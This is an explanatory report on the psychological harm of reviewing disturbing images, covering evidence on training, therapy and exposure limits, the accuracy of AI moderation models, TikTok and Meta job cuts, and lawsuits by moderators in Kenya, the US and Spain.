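Some employers, such as the outsourcing firm TaskUs, try to prepare moderators through regular training. The TaskUs programme combines education in positive psychology with activities meant to help people manage their emotions. Researchers followed moderators on this programme from their second week in the job to their third month. Burnout and secondary traumatic stress stayed about the same, while resilience and satisfaction with helping others fell slightly but remained in the normal range.

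Savio and colleagues, who work for TaskUs, interpret this as evidence that the programme kept symptoms from getting worse. McDonough and colleagues list the programme among interventions with limited success. The scores fit both interpretations because we don't know what would have happened to these moderators without the training.

TaskUs's 18-month study of a later version also had no control group, because the firm offered the training to all 311 moderators. TaskUs says the stable scores prove that such programmes "effectively mitigate the work's impact on moderator health", but the scores would look the same if the training did nothing and the moderators who stayed in the job coped anyway.

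The closest thing to a controlled test is a doctoral dissertation, *Building a Resilient Workforce* (Steiger, 2020), which used records from a US company covering 497 employees in one dataset and 361 in another. Employees who were offered the company's training programme differed significantly in resilience from those who weren't, but the effects were small. When the company made weekly attendance compulsory, neither resilience nor well-being changed significantly. The company hadn't assigned employees at random, so even the small effects may have had other causes.

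These programmes mainly require time. An hour of training gives moderators an hour's break from the queue, but if managers don't reduce the quota to match, moderators may have to look at the same number of images in less time.

### Treating intrusive memories and PTSD

In the most promising treatment for a picture that keeps coming back, the patient briefly recalls the worst moment and then plays Tetris, a video game in which players rotate falling blocks to fit them together. The theory is that the game uses the same limited mental capacity as the remembered picture, so the memory becomes weaker when the mind stores it again.

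In a 2018 trial, Lalitha Iyadurai, Emily Holmes and colleagues tried this with 71 patients in an Oxford emergency department, within six hours of a road accident. Over the next week, patients who played Tetris had 62 per cent fewer intrusive memories than those who filled in a log of their activities. Later trials also found reductions among hospital staff who had distressing memories of working through the Covid-19 pandemic. Their situation is closer to a reviewer's, because they had lived through many upsetting events at work and treated the memories long afterwards.

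Nobody seems to have tested the game in a trial with reviewers. They couldn't stop to play after every harmful image, but they might need it only for the few that really bother them. Gauthier and colleagues found that distress from the worst memory predicted moderators' symptoms, while the number of memories didn't. The trials give good reason to test this use of the game, but they don't show that treating a few memories would prevent PTSD in someone who sees new images every day.

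*Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Workshop for Content Moderators* is a registered pilot study, with working moderators, of a four-session course designed to reduce risks such as intrusive thoughts. The pilot is meant to test whether moderators accept the course and whether it is practical to run. Even if it succeeds, a larger trial would be needed to test whether the course works.

The case for therapy for reviewers who already have PTSD is indirect but strong. Many trials support trauma-focused therapy for PTSD from other causes. The main difference is that a reviewer may go back to similar images the morning after a session, so treatment may need to come with a change of duties.

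The workplace counselling that outsourcing firms offer is usually much less specific and has no comparable trials behind it. The evidence for confidentiality is only a correlation. Moderators at one company who worried that counselling wasn't confidential were more distressed, but distressed people may be more worried about everything. Even so, employers don't need a trial to justify confidentiality, because a moderator who thinks a manager will hear about a session has an obvious reason not to go. In interviews, moderators who had seen CSAM also wanted therapists with experience of such work, because they feared that describing the images could traumatise a therapist without it.

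### Limits, rotation and the right to refuse

None of the measures that limit exposure has a published trial behind it, and the indirect evidence varies.

| Measure | Best available evidence |
|---|---|
| Fewer hours a day on harmful images | Surveys that link daily viewing to distress, although the number of hours showed no clear link |
| Rotation to easier work | Inference from the same surveys |
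| Right to refuse material | Analogy with experiments in which people could control what they saw |

Limiting hours is the simplest measure to justify because moderators who see fewer harmful images should be harmed less. But shorter hours reduce exposure only if the employer also lowers the quota. A moderator who must check the same 1,000 posts in four hours instead of eight sees just as many harmful images.

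Rotation usually leaves the total number of viewings unchanged and spreads them over more people. Whether this reduces total harm depends on how risk grows with exposure. If every image adds the same small risk, rotation shares the harm more fairly but doesn't reduce it. If the risk rises steeply after a certain amount of exposure, rotation could prevent a lot of harm. If the first few images cause most of the harm, rotation could increase the total by exposing more people to them.

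If five reviewers share a queue of violent images that takes one person eight hours a day, each could work on it for a little over an hour and a half every day or for one full day a week. Spence and DeMarco's survey favours the weekly schedule, because only moderators who saw distressing material daily were clearly more distressed. But Gauthier and colleagues suspect that exposure does more harm beyond two to four hours a day, and a full day would exceed that. An outsourcing firm could compare the two schedules by randomly assigning teams to them and following everyone for a year, including those who quit.

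The idea that control makes work less stressful gives some support to the right to refuse an image. Das and colleagues argue that simply knowing one has control can help, whether or not one uses it. But their results are mixed, because people who had to click to uncover each blurred area expected to feel more drained than people who saw the images with no blur.

Workers must also be able to afford to refuse, which is hard when part of their pay depends on reviewing explicit material, as it did at Sama. On a social media platform, a refused image usually goes to a colleague, so the right to refuse does more to protect people with particular vulnerabilities, such as a parent who can't bear pictures of injured children, than to reduce overall exposure.

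### Which measures would suit image labellers?

Fixed blur is a poor choice for labelling training data because a classifier trained on wrong labels learns to repeat the errors, whereas a moderator's mistake affects one post. In the 2020 experiment, strong blur lowered accuracy by 27 percentage points, even though participants only had to sort pictures into broad categories. Labellers may have to make finer distinctions, and active learning can make this harder by selecting the images that are hardest for the classifier.

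The Flinders researchers found almost no loss of accuracy, but their test was easy. They measured accuracy on 14 images that nearly everyone agreed broke the rules, after excluding participants who got more than three of them wrong. They had also replaced or adjusted any blurred picture that people in a pilot couldn't recognise. A real labelling queue would include pictures that become ambiguous when blurred.

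Greyscale obscures shape less but removes colour, which can be the main clue. Without colour, a labeller might be less able to tell blood from mud or a bruise from a shadow. Cartoon effects could hide the small faults that someone checking an image generator's output needs to find.

Adjustable blur is a better fit because a labeller could start with a blurred picture, label it at once if the answer was obvious, and otherwise uncover only the part that mattered. The hover design kept accuracy up with broad categories, so a developer could test it with its own, more detailed categories. But the benefit would shrink if active learning sent labellers mostly difficult pictures, because they would have to uncover nearly every picture.

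Limits on exposure should be easier to introduce for labellers than for moderators, because training images can wait, while a harmful post can spread until a moderator reviews it. The developer can also mix harmless pictures into each batch, cap the number of harmful ones each person sees per day, and pay by the hour so that labellers don't lose money by working more slowly.

A right to refuse could also be more useful to labellers, because the developer can often leave a skipped picture out of the labelled set instead of passing it to someone else. But if everyone skips the worst pictures, the classifier won't learn to recognise them. The developer would then need a few willing, well-supported people to label a small number of such pictures, and would have to monitor their wellbeing closely.

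## Can automated review replace human viewing?

Automated review has already replaced much of the human viewing on the largest platforms, but people still review ambiguous cases and appeals, and check the software. Whether those people are better off depends on which images the software removes from their queue. If it removes only the harmless ones, each remaining reviewer can see far more harmful images than before.

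### How accurate are current models?

Older classifiers learn each category from labelled examples. Newer systems use general-purpose AI models that read images and text together and can apply a platform's written rules directly. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on 4,000 real posts from the social network Bluesky. Two of the researchers labelled every post, and a third settled their disagreements.

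Google's Gemini 3.5 did best overall. The table gives its recall and its precision (the share of flagged posts that were harmful).

| Posts tested (1,000 of each) | Share that were harmful | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random posts | 2.7% | 55% | 67% |
| Posts similar to ones Bluesky had moderated | 34.6% | 80% | 87% |
| Posts Bluesky had moderated | 83.7% | 88% | 97% |

On random posts, nearly half of what Gemini flagged was harmless, and it missed a third of the harmful posts. The share of false alarms was high partly because harmful posts are rare. The harmful posts in the random sample may also have been harder to recognise than those Bluesky had already caught. There were only about 27 of them, so the share of harmful posts Gemini catches in general could plausibly be anywhere from under half to over four-fifths.

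In Bluesky's own system, software labels sexual and graphic images, and people label threats, intolerance and rudeness. In a random sample of posts, every post the system flagged was harmful, but it caught only 12 per cent of the harmful ones. Gemini was therefore a large improvement, though these figures include rude text and don't measure performance on violent images alone.

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with professional reviewers on 1,500 videos. The researchers work for Zefr, a company that helps advertisers avoid unsuitable content. On the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high, the reviewers scored 0.98 and the best models 0.91. This comparison probably favours the reviewers, because the correct answers seem to have been their own labels after a senior colleague corrected a sample.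 Human review cost about 65 cents a video, compared with 2 to 4 cents for the two best models.

Among risky videos of death, injury and military conflict, OpenAI's GPT-4o missed 36 per cent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash missed 5 per cent and the human reviewers missed 4 per cent. Both models are old by late 2026, and the researchers left out the most graphic footage. Some mistakes were about context. For example, all six models classed a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as being about drugs, alcohol or tobacco.

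### The cases that still go to people

Better software can't settle every ambiguous case, because people don't agree on the answers. When two of the models in the Bluesky study disagreed about a post, two researchers independently judged which had made the better decision. Their agreement was only fair, at 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Many of these posts could be classed as either rude or harmless, depending on how one read the rules.

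Automated review also has difficulty with new kinds of abuse, because a company can't write a rule for a model until someone has noticed the pattern, and that person will probably have watched several examples. In March 2026 British MPs asked TikTok about a police report that sex offenders were using the app's virtual gifts to reward children for certain acts on livestreams. One MP said a human would have spotted this instantly, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Follow-up on Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms inquiry* (2026). That is far from certain on a platform that receives 100 million videos a day.

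TikTok's safety teams now concentrate on complex areas such as appeals and fast-moving events, according to Social TV's *TikTok strengthens platform safety efforts*. If a user appeals, a moderator may have to open a video that the software removed without anyone watching it. Decisions with legal consequences also need people, as Amazon's mistaken reports of possible CSAM show.

Someone also has to check the software. Reviewers can estimate what it misses by looking at a random sample of what it allowed, where harmful images are rare. Checking what it removed is much harder on them. At the 88 per cent precision that Gemini achieved on moderated posts, about 880 of every 1,000 removed posts would be harmful.

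### Why a shorter queue can be worse

Suppose a queue of 10,000 images contains 500 harmful ones. If ten reviewers check 1,000 images each, each reviewer sees 50 harmful images on average. If software first clears 9,000 harmless images, one reviewer can check the remaining 1,000, half of which are harmful. The total number of harmful images people see is still 500, but one person now sees them all, ten times as many as each reviewer saw without the software.

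The employer could prevent this by keeping all ten reviewers and cutting the quota to 100 images each. Each reviewer would then see 50 harmful images, as before, but the employer would save nothing on wages.

The result can reverse if the software also removes clear violations without anyone seeing them. The last column of the table shows what a reviewer with a quota of 1,000 would see if the employer filled the quota from similar queues.

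| What the software does (invented figures) | Images left for people | Harmful images among them | Harmful images per 1,000 reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 | 500 | 50 |
| Clears 9,000 harmless images | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Also removes 400 harmful images | 600 | 100 | 167 |
| Removes 480 harmful images instead of 400 | 520 | 20 | 38 |

Removing 400 of the 500 harmful images cuts total exposure by 80 per cent, but a reviewer with a full quota then sees more than three times as many harmful images as at the start. That reviewer is better off only if the software removes at least 474, or about 95 per cent. A company can therefore truthfully report a large fall in total exposure while the work gets worse for the remaining reviewers.

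A tenfold rise is plausible. In the Bluesky study, harmful posts were about 13 times as common among posts similar to moderated ones as among random posts, although the researchers chose these posts for a test rather than taking them from a moderator's queue. Quotas can also be high. A speaker in a House of Lords debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *TikTok*, said that a British moderator had to check 1,200 videos a day. If half were harmful, the moderator would see 600 harmful videos a day.

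The example also assumes that the software never clears a harmful image by mistake. In practice it will, and moderators may then see fewer harmful images because some reach users without human review.

### TikTok's job cuts

In 2021 TikTok began removing clear violations in the United States and Canada before a person had watched them. Kastrenakes reported in The Verge that this was partly to limit how many distressing videos moderators had to see. By October 2024 software was removing 80 per cent of the content that broke TikTok's rules, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *TikTok plans mass job cuts on UK moderation and safety teams* (2024). Elton's *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (2026) reports that TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97 per cent of them with automated detection.

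In August 2025 TikTok announced plans to cut hundreds of moderation jobs in London, and it completed the cuts by the end of the year. More followed in 2026:

- In July it cut trust and safety staff in Singapore, and media reports mentioned Malaysia, Indonesia and Europe as well, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026).
- It planned to cut about 300 jobs in Dublin, according to Delo.ua's *Епоха ШІ забирає роботу*.
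- In August it announced the closure of its Nashville office, with the loss of 250 jobs, some of them in moderation, as Hutchinson (2026), in *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees*, reports.

AI isn't the only reason for these cuts. TikTok described the Nashville closure as a reorganisation for efficiency, according to Begeek's *TikTok réduit ses équipes de modération aux États-Unis* (2026). *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that TikTok and Meta are also moving some of the work elsewhere.

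TikTok argues that automation is faster and more effective. Ali Law, its policy director for northern Europe, says newer models interpret context better and can distinguish a knife in a cooking video from one in a violent attack, according to V2 Radio's *TikTok boss insists teens safety not at risk from AI moderation*. Law also told MPs that some of the people who lost their jobs had labelled content for AI, and that technical development had "overtaken" that work.

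At the same hearing, Law said that 76 per cent less graphic violent or sexualised content now reached human moderators. This is the most relevant figure for moderators' health, and if it is right, automation has prevented a great deal of harmful viewing. Law didn't specify the period or how many moderators remained, so we can't calculate exposure per person. If hours and quotas stayed the same, the average moderator would see more of this material only if TikTok cut more than 76 per cent of the people reviewing it.

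TikTok's removal figures are consistent with a large fall. It removed about 153 million videos in the last quarter of 2024, according to its letter to MPs (TikTok, 2026). If software removed 80 per cent of those, people removed about 31 million. In the second quarter of 2026, people removed fewer than 6 million. But these numbers leave out videos that moderators watched and left up, and any automated detections they confirmed.

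The workers object mainly on the grounds of jobs, union rights and users' safety. TikTok announced the London redundancies seven days before a ballot on union recognition, according to Foxglove's *TikTok faces first legal action over unlawful union-busting in London*. TechRepublic's *TikTok Faces Legal Action in UK as Dismissed Staff Allege ‘Union Busting’* (2026) reports that former staff have since filed an employment tribunal claim. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, told Elton that human moderators protect the public from what the software misses, including child sexual exploitation and terrorism.

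During an earlier round of cuts in 2024, John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union argued that AI moderation still depends on exploited moderators in poorer countries. His claim gets some support from TikTok, which told MPs in 2025 that moderation would improve "through the use of AI, third parties and specialist teams" (Nation.Cymru, *TikTok fails to ease MPs’ concerns over AI moderation*, 2025). Some of the viewing may therefore have moved to outside firms. The MPs complained that TikTok hadn't shared the data behind its safety claims. Law later said that TikTok had given some of the data to Ofcom, the British regulator.

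Losing the job stops the exposure, but it doesn't necessarily make a moderator well, especially one who can't find other work.

### Meta's smaller teams

By June 2026, Meta was already using AI for half of its content review, and it wanted to replace more than 90 per cent of the human work for some types of content by the end of the year (The News International, *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI*, 2026). In November, Meta said its newer systems made 13 per cent fewer mistakes than people and found 10 per cent more violations (Harrison Dupré, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, 2026).

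Meta employees told the Guardian that the automated systems handled nuance poorly, especially in languages other than English, and removed posts they shouldn't have. Both accounts could be true, because Meta's figures are averages and could hide poor results in less common languages.

*Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes a Guardian passage in which the employees also described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. If AI handles half of a team's cases and the company cuts two-thirds of the team, each remaining reviewer gets 50 per cent more cases, and probably harder ones.

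Heer also quotes the writer Charles Arthur, who points out that critics object both when moderation traumatises people and when AI takes the jobs. But a company could compromise by using AI to remove the worst images and spending part of the savings on lower quotas for the reviewers who stay.

### Can models label the images for a filter?

AI models can also reduce the labelling needed to build a filter. For DALL·E 2, that work began with people gathering examples. In the Bluesky study, Gemini did about as well on random posts when given the platform's written policy (an F1 score of 0.60) as when given examples of past decisions (0.59). A developer may therefore be able to describe a category in words instead of paying people to collect pictures of it.

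The models may still depend on earlier human viewing. Meta, for example, trained its moderation model on human moderators' decisions, according to RedUSERS's *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026).

Developers also can't rely on the new labels without checks. If Gemini labelled a million images as accurately as it labelled the random Bluesky posts, and 27,000 of them were harmful, it would:

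- correctly mark about 18,000 as harmful
- miss about 9,000 harmful images
- wrongly mark about 15,000 harmless images as harmful

For a training-data filter, the harmful images it misses matter most. Reviewers could look for them in a random sample of the images it marked harmless. A sample of 10,000 would include only about 90 harmful images, so the work would be fairly mild but slow.

Another method is to have several models label each image and send people only the images on which the models disagree. This saves a lot of viewing, but it can't reveal mistakes that all the models share, such as the one about the caffeine video. Reviewers would still need to check a sample of the labels on which the models agreed.

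A specialised safety model doesn't necessarily label content better than a general-purpose one. Llama Guard, a Meta model built to check what people ask AI systems and what the systems produce, scored 0.14 on random Bluesky posts under its own rules and 0.24 when the researchers gave it Bluesky's policy. The general-purpose model it was based on scored 0.44 with that policy.

### Can generated pictures replace real examples?

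A developer could also use an image generator to make the harmful examples. The prompt would serve as a provisional label, and nobody would have to search through photographs of real injuries. The developer could request pairs that differ in one respect, such as a knife in a kitchen and a knife in a fight, to train the classifier on the differences that make an image harmful.

But a generator doesn't always produce what the prompt describes, so people or another model must check the results. People who check them still see violent pictures, and knowing that a picture is fictional makes it only a little less upsetting. The method is also unsuitable for CSAM, because making realistic synthetic examples can be a crime.

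The classifier might also learn to recognise generated pictures instead of violence. If all its violent examples had the same glossy look, it could classify similar pictures perfectly but miss a grainy photograph of a real attack. The developer would have to test it on real photographs that people had labelled.

*Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) raises a similar concern about text. It compares how AI moderators perform on synthetic and human-curated data, and recommends keeping people involved. Its human-curated test combines ten existing datasets, so it reuses labels that people had already written. Image developers could share test sets in the same way to spare new labellers from viewing the material, although they would need to add examples as new kinds of abuse appeared.

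## Who is legally responsible when reviewers are harmed?

A reviewer's employer normally has a legal duty to take reasonable care of the reviewer's health, including mental health. It is much less certain whether a client company such as Meta or OpenAI shares this duty when an outsourcing firm does the hiring, and no court seems to have decided the question after a full trial. Facebook, now Meta, settled its main American case for $52 million without accepting liability. The Kenyan claims against it, which began in 2022, do not appear to have had a full hearing yet.

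### What a reviewer has to prove

The details vary between countries, but in much of the English-speaking world a reviewer who sues for negligence has to prove roughly four things:

1. The company owed the reviewer a duty of care.
2. It failed to take reasonable precautions.
3. The reviewer has a recognised injury, which often means a psychiatric illness rather than ordinary distress.
4. The company's failure caused the injury or contributed to it.

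Companies will find it hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable, because many already offer counselling or resilience training for it. Moderators will find it harder to prove that a particular precaution would have helped. Without trials showing that measures such as blurring prevent lasting injury, an employer can argue that leaving them out made no difference. A moderator who had to review graphic material for ten hours a day probably has a better case, because the employer could have cut the hours.

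To prove an injury, the reviewer will usually need a clinician's diagnosis rather than a high questionnaire score. The reviewer also has to show that the illness didn't begin before the job. Few people have a record of their earlier mental health, but recruitment tests like those at TaskUs could help a reviewer who was well when hired.

Workers' compensation schemes pay for illness caused by work, whether or not the employer was at fault. In return, American employees usually can't sue their own employer for negligence, which gives an outsourcing firm's staff a reason to sue the client instead. In Kenya, moderators have also claimed that the companies violated their constitutional rights to dignity and fair labour practices. Such a claim could succeed without a diagnosis, although compensation for an illness would still need medical evidence.

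| Case | Main claim | Companies' reply | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US moderators against Facebook (2018) | The work caused PTSD and other injuries | Facebook denied the allegations | Settled in 2020; a judge approved the settlement in 2021 |
| Daniel Motaung against Sama and Meta, Kenya (2022) | Poor conditions and too little mental health support | Sama says it dismissed him lawfully; Meta says it wasn't his employer | No trial yet reported |
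| About 185 moderators against Meta, Sama and Majorel, Kenya (2023) | Unsafe work and sham redundancies | Meta says Sama was the employer; Sama says the redundancies were genuine | No trial yet reported |
| 30 former Sama workers against Sama and Meta, Kenya (2026) | Exploitation and invalid secrecy agreements | No reply reported | New claim |
| A moderator in Barcelona (ruling in 2024) | The work caused his mental illness | The dispute was over whether it was an ordinary illness | A labour court ruled in his favour |
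| FIST, a union, against Telus and Meta, Spain (2026) | The Barcelona redundancies were retaliation | Telus cites the end of its contract with Meta | No ruling yet reported |

### What Facebook agreed to in 2020

The American settlement covered people who had moderated Facebook for contractors in California, Arizona, Texas and Florida. Each could receive $1,000 for medical screening, and more for treatment if they needed it, according to the Star-Advertiser's *Scarred Facebook moderators to get $52M for mental health*. Facebook also promised on-site coaching and tools that gave moderators more control over how they viewed images.

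Impact Fund's *Three Brave Content Moderators Take On Facebook On Behalf Of Thousands*, an account by one of the moderators' lawyers, puts the final number of people covered at over 14,000. The settlement averaged about $3,700 per person before legal fees. The screening payments alone would have taken $14 million if everyone had claimed one. The workplace changes applied more widely than the payments, covering all of Facebook's moderation in the United States and not just the four states.

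A California judge gave final approval to Facebook's $52 million settlement with content moderators in July 2021, according to PR Newswire's *Facebook To Pay $52 Million To Class Of Content Moderators* (2021). A judge approving a settlement decides whether its terms are fair to the people it covers, not whether the company harmed them. Facebook denied wrongdoing, according to the website Top Class Actions. The settlement is therefore weak evidence about how often moderation causes PTSD, and it doesn't require other American courts to treat Facebook as responsible for its contractors' staff.

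### Was Meta the Kenyan moderators' employer?

In June 2023 Byram Ongaya, a judge at Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court, decided that Meta, as Sama's client, was responsible for the reviewers. His ruling no longer stands, but it is still the most detailed judicial argument for holding a client responsible. *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (2024), a later appeal judgment published by Kenya Law, the country's official law reporter, reproduces much of it.

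Ongaya looked at what each company did. Meta provided the work, the software moderators used and the money to pay them. It also used digital tools to supervise them and calculate their pay. Sama recruited and trained them, managed them day to day and supplied the building. Ongaya therefore called Meta the principal employer and Sama its agent, which also made Sama an employer. He reached this conclusion without seeing a contract that divided the duties between the companies.

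He described another route to liability. Kenya's Occupational Safety and Health Act gives whoever controls a workplace safety duties that are separate from an employer's duties to its employees. If a review queue counts as a workplace, a client that controls it could be responsible for its safety without employing the reviewers.

Ongaya ordered the companies to provide proper medical and psychiatric care instead of "wellness counselling". He found that the work was inherently hazardous, and noted that Sama had in effect acknowledged this by employing counsellors. But this was an interim ruling, meant only to protect people until a trial.

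On 20 September 2024 the Court of Appeal set the whole ruling aside, including the order for psychiatric care. The appeal judges held that Ongaya had decided disputed facts too early. They said the moderators' alleged sickness and its cause were "key issues to be resolved during the hearing", and mentioned claims that the moderators had produced only one medical report, about insomnia. They didn't decide whether anyone was ill or whether Meta was an employer.

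The moderators have since filed much more medical evidence, including the diagnoses of severe PTSD. The Standard's *The human cost of keeping social media clean* reports that at least 40 of the moderators had been misusing alcohol, drugs or medicines such as sleeping pills to cope. Sama can no longer rely on the lack of medical reports, but it can still dispute the diagnoses and what caused the conditions.

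On the same day, the Court of Appeal refused to remove Meta from the two cases. Meta had argued that it was a foreign company with no business in Kenya, and that the written contracts named Sama as the employer. The moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, replied that Facebook had millions of Kenyan users, earned money from them and paid Kenya's digital service tax. In Kenya Law's *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024), the judges treat whether Meta employed the moderators and whether it did business in Kenya as questions of fact for a full hearing.

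NTV Kenya's *Court of Appeal rules Meta can be sued in Kenyan courts* reports both decisions. In a history of the cases, Nothias, a researcher at New York University, mentions only the refusal to remove Meta. That omission makes the moderators' position look stronger than it is.

The parties also tried to settle through mediation, which began in August 2023 and collapsed in October. Mutemi accused the companies of stalling, while Sama told AFP that it hoped talks would continue, according to eNCA, a South African broadcaster. In December the labour court refused to hold Meta and Sama in contempt of its earlier orders (TimesLIVE, 2023).

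The labour court postponed two further rulings in February 2026, according to Capital FM's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners* (2026). In April it ordered a Meta director, Laura O'Hanlon, to face cross-examination. The moderators dispute her written evidence that Meta had no part in hiring or dismissing them and that its moderation system had no surveillance features. Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) reports that witnesses for Sama must also appear and that the parties were waiting for a hearing date. Both disputed points matter for liability because Ongaya's argument depended on how much control Meta had.

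Reports conflict on how much money is at stake. ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* says the moderators want $1.6 billion, but Nothias links a claim for 1.6 billion to a separate case about Facebook posts during Ethiopia's civil war. If 185 people each received the 50 million shillings they reportedly want for mental distress, the total would be about $70 million.

### The claim for 3.6 billion shillings

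A Kenyan case reported in August 2026 involves work closer to building AI. The 30 claimants used to work for Sama on contracts for Meta. Muthoni (2026) calls them moderators in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, but the lead claimant, whom the court papers call MAE, describes classifying, labelling and transcribing images and videos. Some of the footage came from Meta's smart glasses, and the workers also had a manual for training AI.

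MAE alleges that he learned only on his first day of this work that everything on his screen would be sexual. He says this wasn't in his job description, and that when he protested, he was given a secrecy agreement to sign. He also says the material included sexual and violent content involving minors, and that neither company gave him any support. Sama made him redundant in April 2026. The group wants the court to declare the secrecy agreement void and to find that both companies violated their rights.

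The reported sums are inconsistent. At 100 million shillings each, 30 people would receive 3 billion shillings, but the reported total is 3.6 billion, enough for 36 people. Either total would give each person far more than American moderators received, since 100 million shillings is worth over $750,000. Claimants can ask for any sum, so the amount claimed doesn't show what the case is worth.

None of these allegations has reached trial. Muthoni quotes denials from Meta and Sama, but they seem to concern the older case, in which the companies said that professionals at the workplace looked after moderators' mental health. Muthoni doesn't mention any psychiatric diagnoses among the 30 workers, so their claim about consent and working conditions may be stronger than their claim about psychological injury, unless they produce medical evidence later.

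### Spain, Ireland and Ghana

In January 2024 a labour court in Barcelona ruled that moderating content for Meta through Telus's local company had caused a man's mental illness, and that his sick leave counted as a work accident. The case was about how to classify his leave, so it didn't establish that Meta had been negligent.

FIST, a minority union, told a court in September 2026 that the 2,062 Barcelona redundancies were retaliation against workers for exercising their rights, The Straits Times reports. The dispute isn't about psychological injury, but it could still help injured reviewers, because the contract that Catalonia's High Court has requested from Meta could show who controlled the work. Ongaya had to decide who controlled the work without seeing such a contract.

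In Ireland, the former moderator Chris Gray sued Facebook and the outsourcing firm CPL in December 2019, saying the work had given him PTSD. Other moderators later sued too. Facebook said it provided training and psychological support. In Ghana, lawyers were preparing claims in 2025 for people who had moderated Meta's content for Majorel in Accra. Neither group seems to have obtained a judgment on liability.

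### Does the same law protect people who work for AI developers?

An employer owes reviewers the same duty of care whether they check Facebook posts or generated pictures. If an AI developer employs its labellers or red-teamers directly, those workers don't have to prove that a client shares responsibility. They still have to prove an injury and its cause, which could be difficult for a red-teamer who has also moderated real photographs.

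Outsourced labellers face the same problem as the Kenyan moderators. Foxglove (2023), which supports the moderators' case, argued that Ongaya's reasoning could make OpenAI the "true employer" of people who worked for it through Sama. Foxglove said this would depend on a later court confirming the ruling, but the Court of Appeal set it aside.

Even if a trial judge adopts the same reasoning, the result may vary between AI developers. A developer that brings labellers into its own software, scores their answers and decides who stays on the project would closely match Ongaya's description of Meta. One that sends an outsourcing firm a batch of images and gets labels back has much less control. OpenAI's statement that it set no productivity targets for Sama's labellers would help its defence, if true, but a developer can also control labellers in other ways.

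Workers may struggle to prove what the client controlled. Kauna Malgwi, a former Facebook moderator, asked Sama and Meta for the data they held about her. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, Sama gave her an incomplete set and didn't disclose that it had shared her data with Meta, but Meta's reply indicated that it had. Many clients receive some data about a contractor's staff without employing them, so this sharing doesn't by itself prove that Meta employed her.

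Informal work is even harder to trace. The Decoder reports that Chinese AI companies use Kenyan workers who get their tasks through WhatsApp groups, where performance rankings appear daily. These workers may not know which company to sue.

AI data workers have also sued in the United States over psychological harm. In January 2025 contractors for Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, alleged that they had to write disturbing prompts about violence and abuse without proper support. Writing such prompts is close to what red-teamers do. Scale AI said that it warned workers about sensitive projects, let them opt out and offered wellness programmes. The allegations concern writing prompts rather than looking at images all day.

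### When the contract says "self-employed"

Many online labellers work as independent contractors, which can leave them without sick pay, workers' compensation or an employer's duty of care. Courts in many countries may still find that they are employees, because they consider who sets the hours, supervises the work and can end it, as well as what the contract says.

Kenya's Court of Appeal took a similar approach in July 2026, holding that employers can't use a contract's wording to deny workers their statutory rights, according to Kamau (2026), in *Court of Appeal Delivers Major Win for Casual Workers*. The case was about county staff on repeated short-term contracts, so it doesn't settle whether the same rule protects labellers who choose tasks on a website. africapractice's *Protecting workers in digital supply chains* argues that Kenya's 2007 labour laws don't account for this kind of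 remote work.

The European Union has gone further for people who work through online platforms. Under its platform work directive, a worker is presumed to be an employee if the facts show that the platform directs and controls them, unless the platform proves otherwise. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put this into national law, so there has been almost no time to see how it works for image labellers. It also won't help labellers who work outside the EU, such as those in Nairobi or rural India.

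### Can reviewers sign away the right to sue?

A consent form can warn people what they will see, record that they agreed to see it, or try to stop them from suing if it harms them. Companies sometimes combine these. The published parts of xAI's waiver contain a warning and a pledge to work with offensive material, but signing these isn't the same as giving up the right to sue for injury.

Many legal systems limit a company's ability to use a contract to avoid responsibility for harm to workers. In England, a business can't use a contract to exclude liability for personal injury, including mental harm, that its negligence causes. In California, an employer can't use a contract to avoid its duty to pay workers' compensation. An independent contractor may have less protection, particularly if the contract also requires private arbitration.

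A written warning could help either side in a lawsuit. The company's lawyers could argue that the reviewer understood the risk and chose to take it, or that the company took reasonable care by explaining the work. But a company that warned of possible trauma can't easily claim that the trauma was unforeseeable. Much would depend on whether the reviewer had a real choice. Someone who gets the warning before accepting a job can refuse more easily than a migrant moderator who gets it after moving to Nairobi.

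Secrecy agreements don't normally remove the right to sue, but they can make people afraid to use it. According to Muthoni, the Sama exit form in the August 2026 case forbids former workers from discussing the company or their work for five years. In March 2026, a Sama manager told staff to pass every press enquiry to the company without answering it. A business can have good reasons for secrecy, especially when the footage shows people's private lives. The law could protect the people filmed without stopping a reviewer from describing the work to a doctor, lawyer or safety inspector. Both Kenyan groups have asked the court to declare their agreements invalid, and it has not yet ruled on either request.

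### What unions want and what the law requires

In May 2023 more than 150 people who had worked on content for Meta, OpenAI and TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, agreed in Nairobi to form a union, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. A global alliance of moderators' unions, formed in 2025, wants companies to limit exposure to traumatic material, drop unrealistic quotas, train supervisors to recognise trauma, and pay for mental health care after people leave. Unlike counselling at work, that care would reach former moderators, whom most surveys miss.

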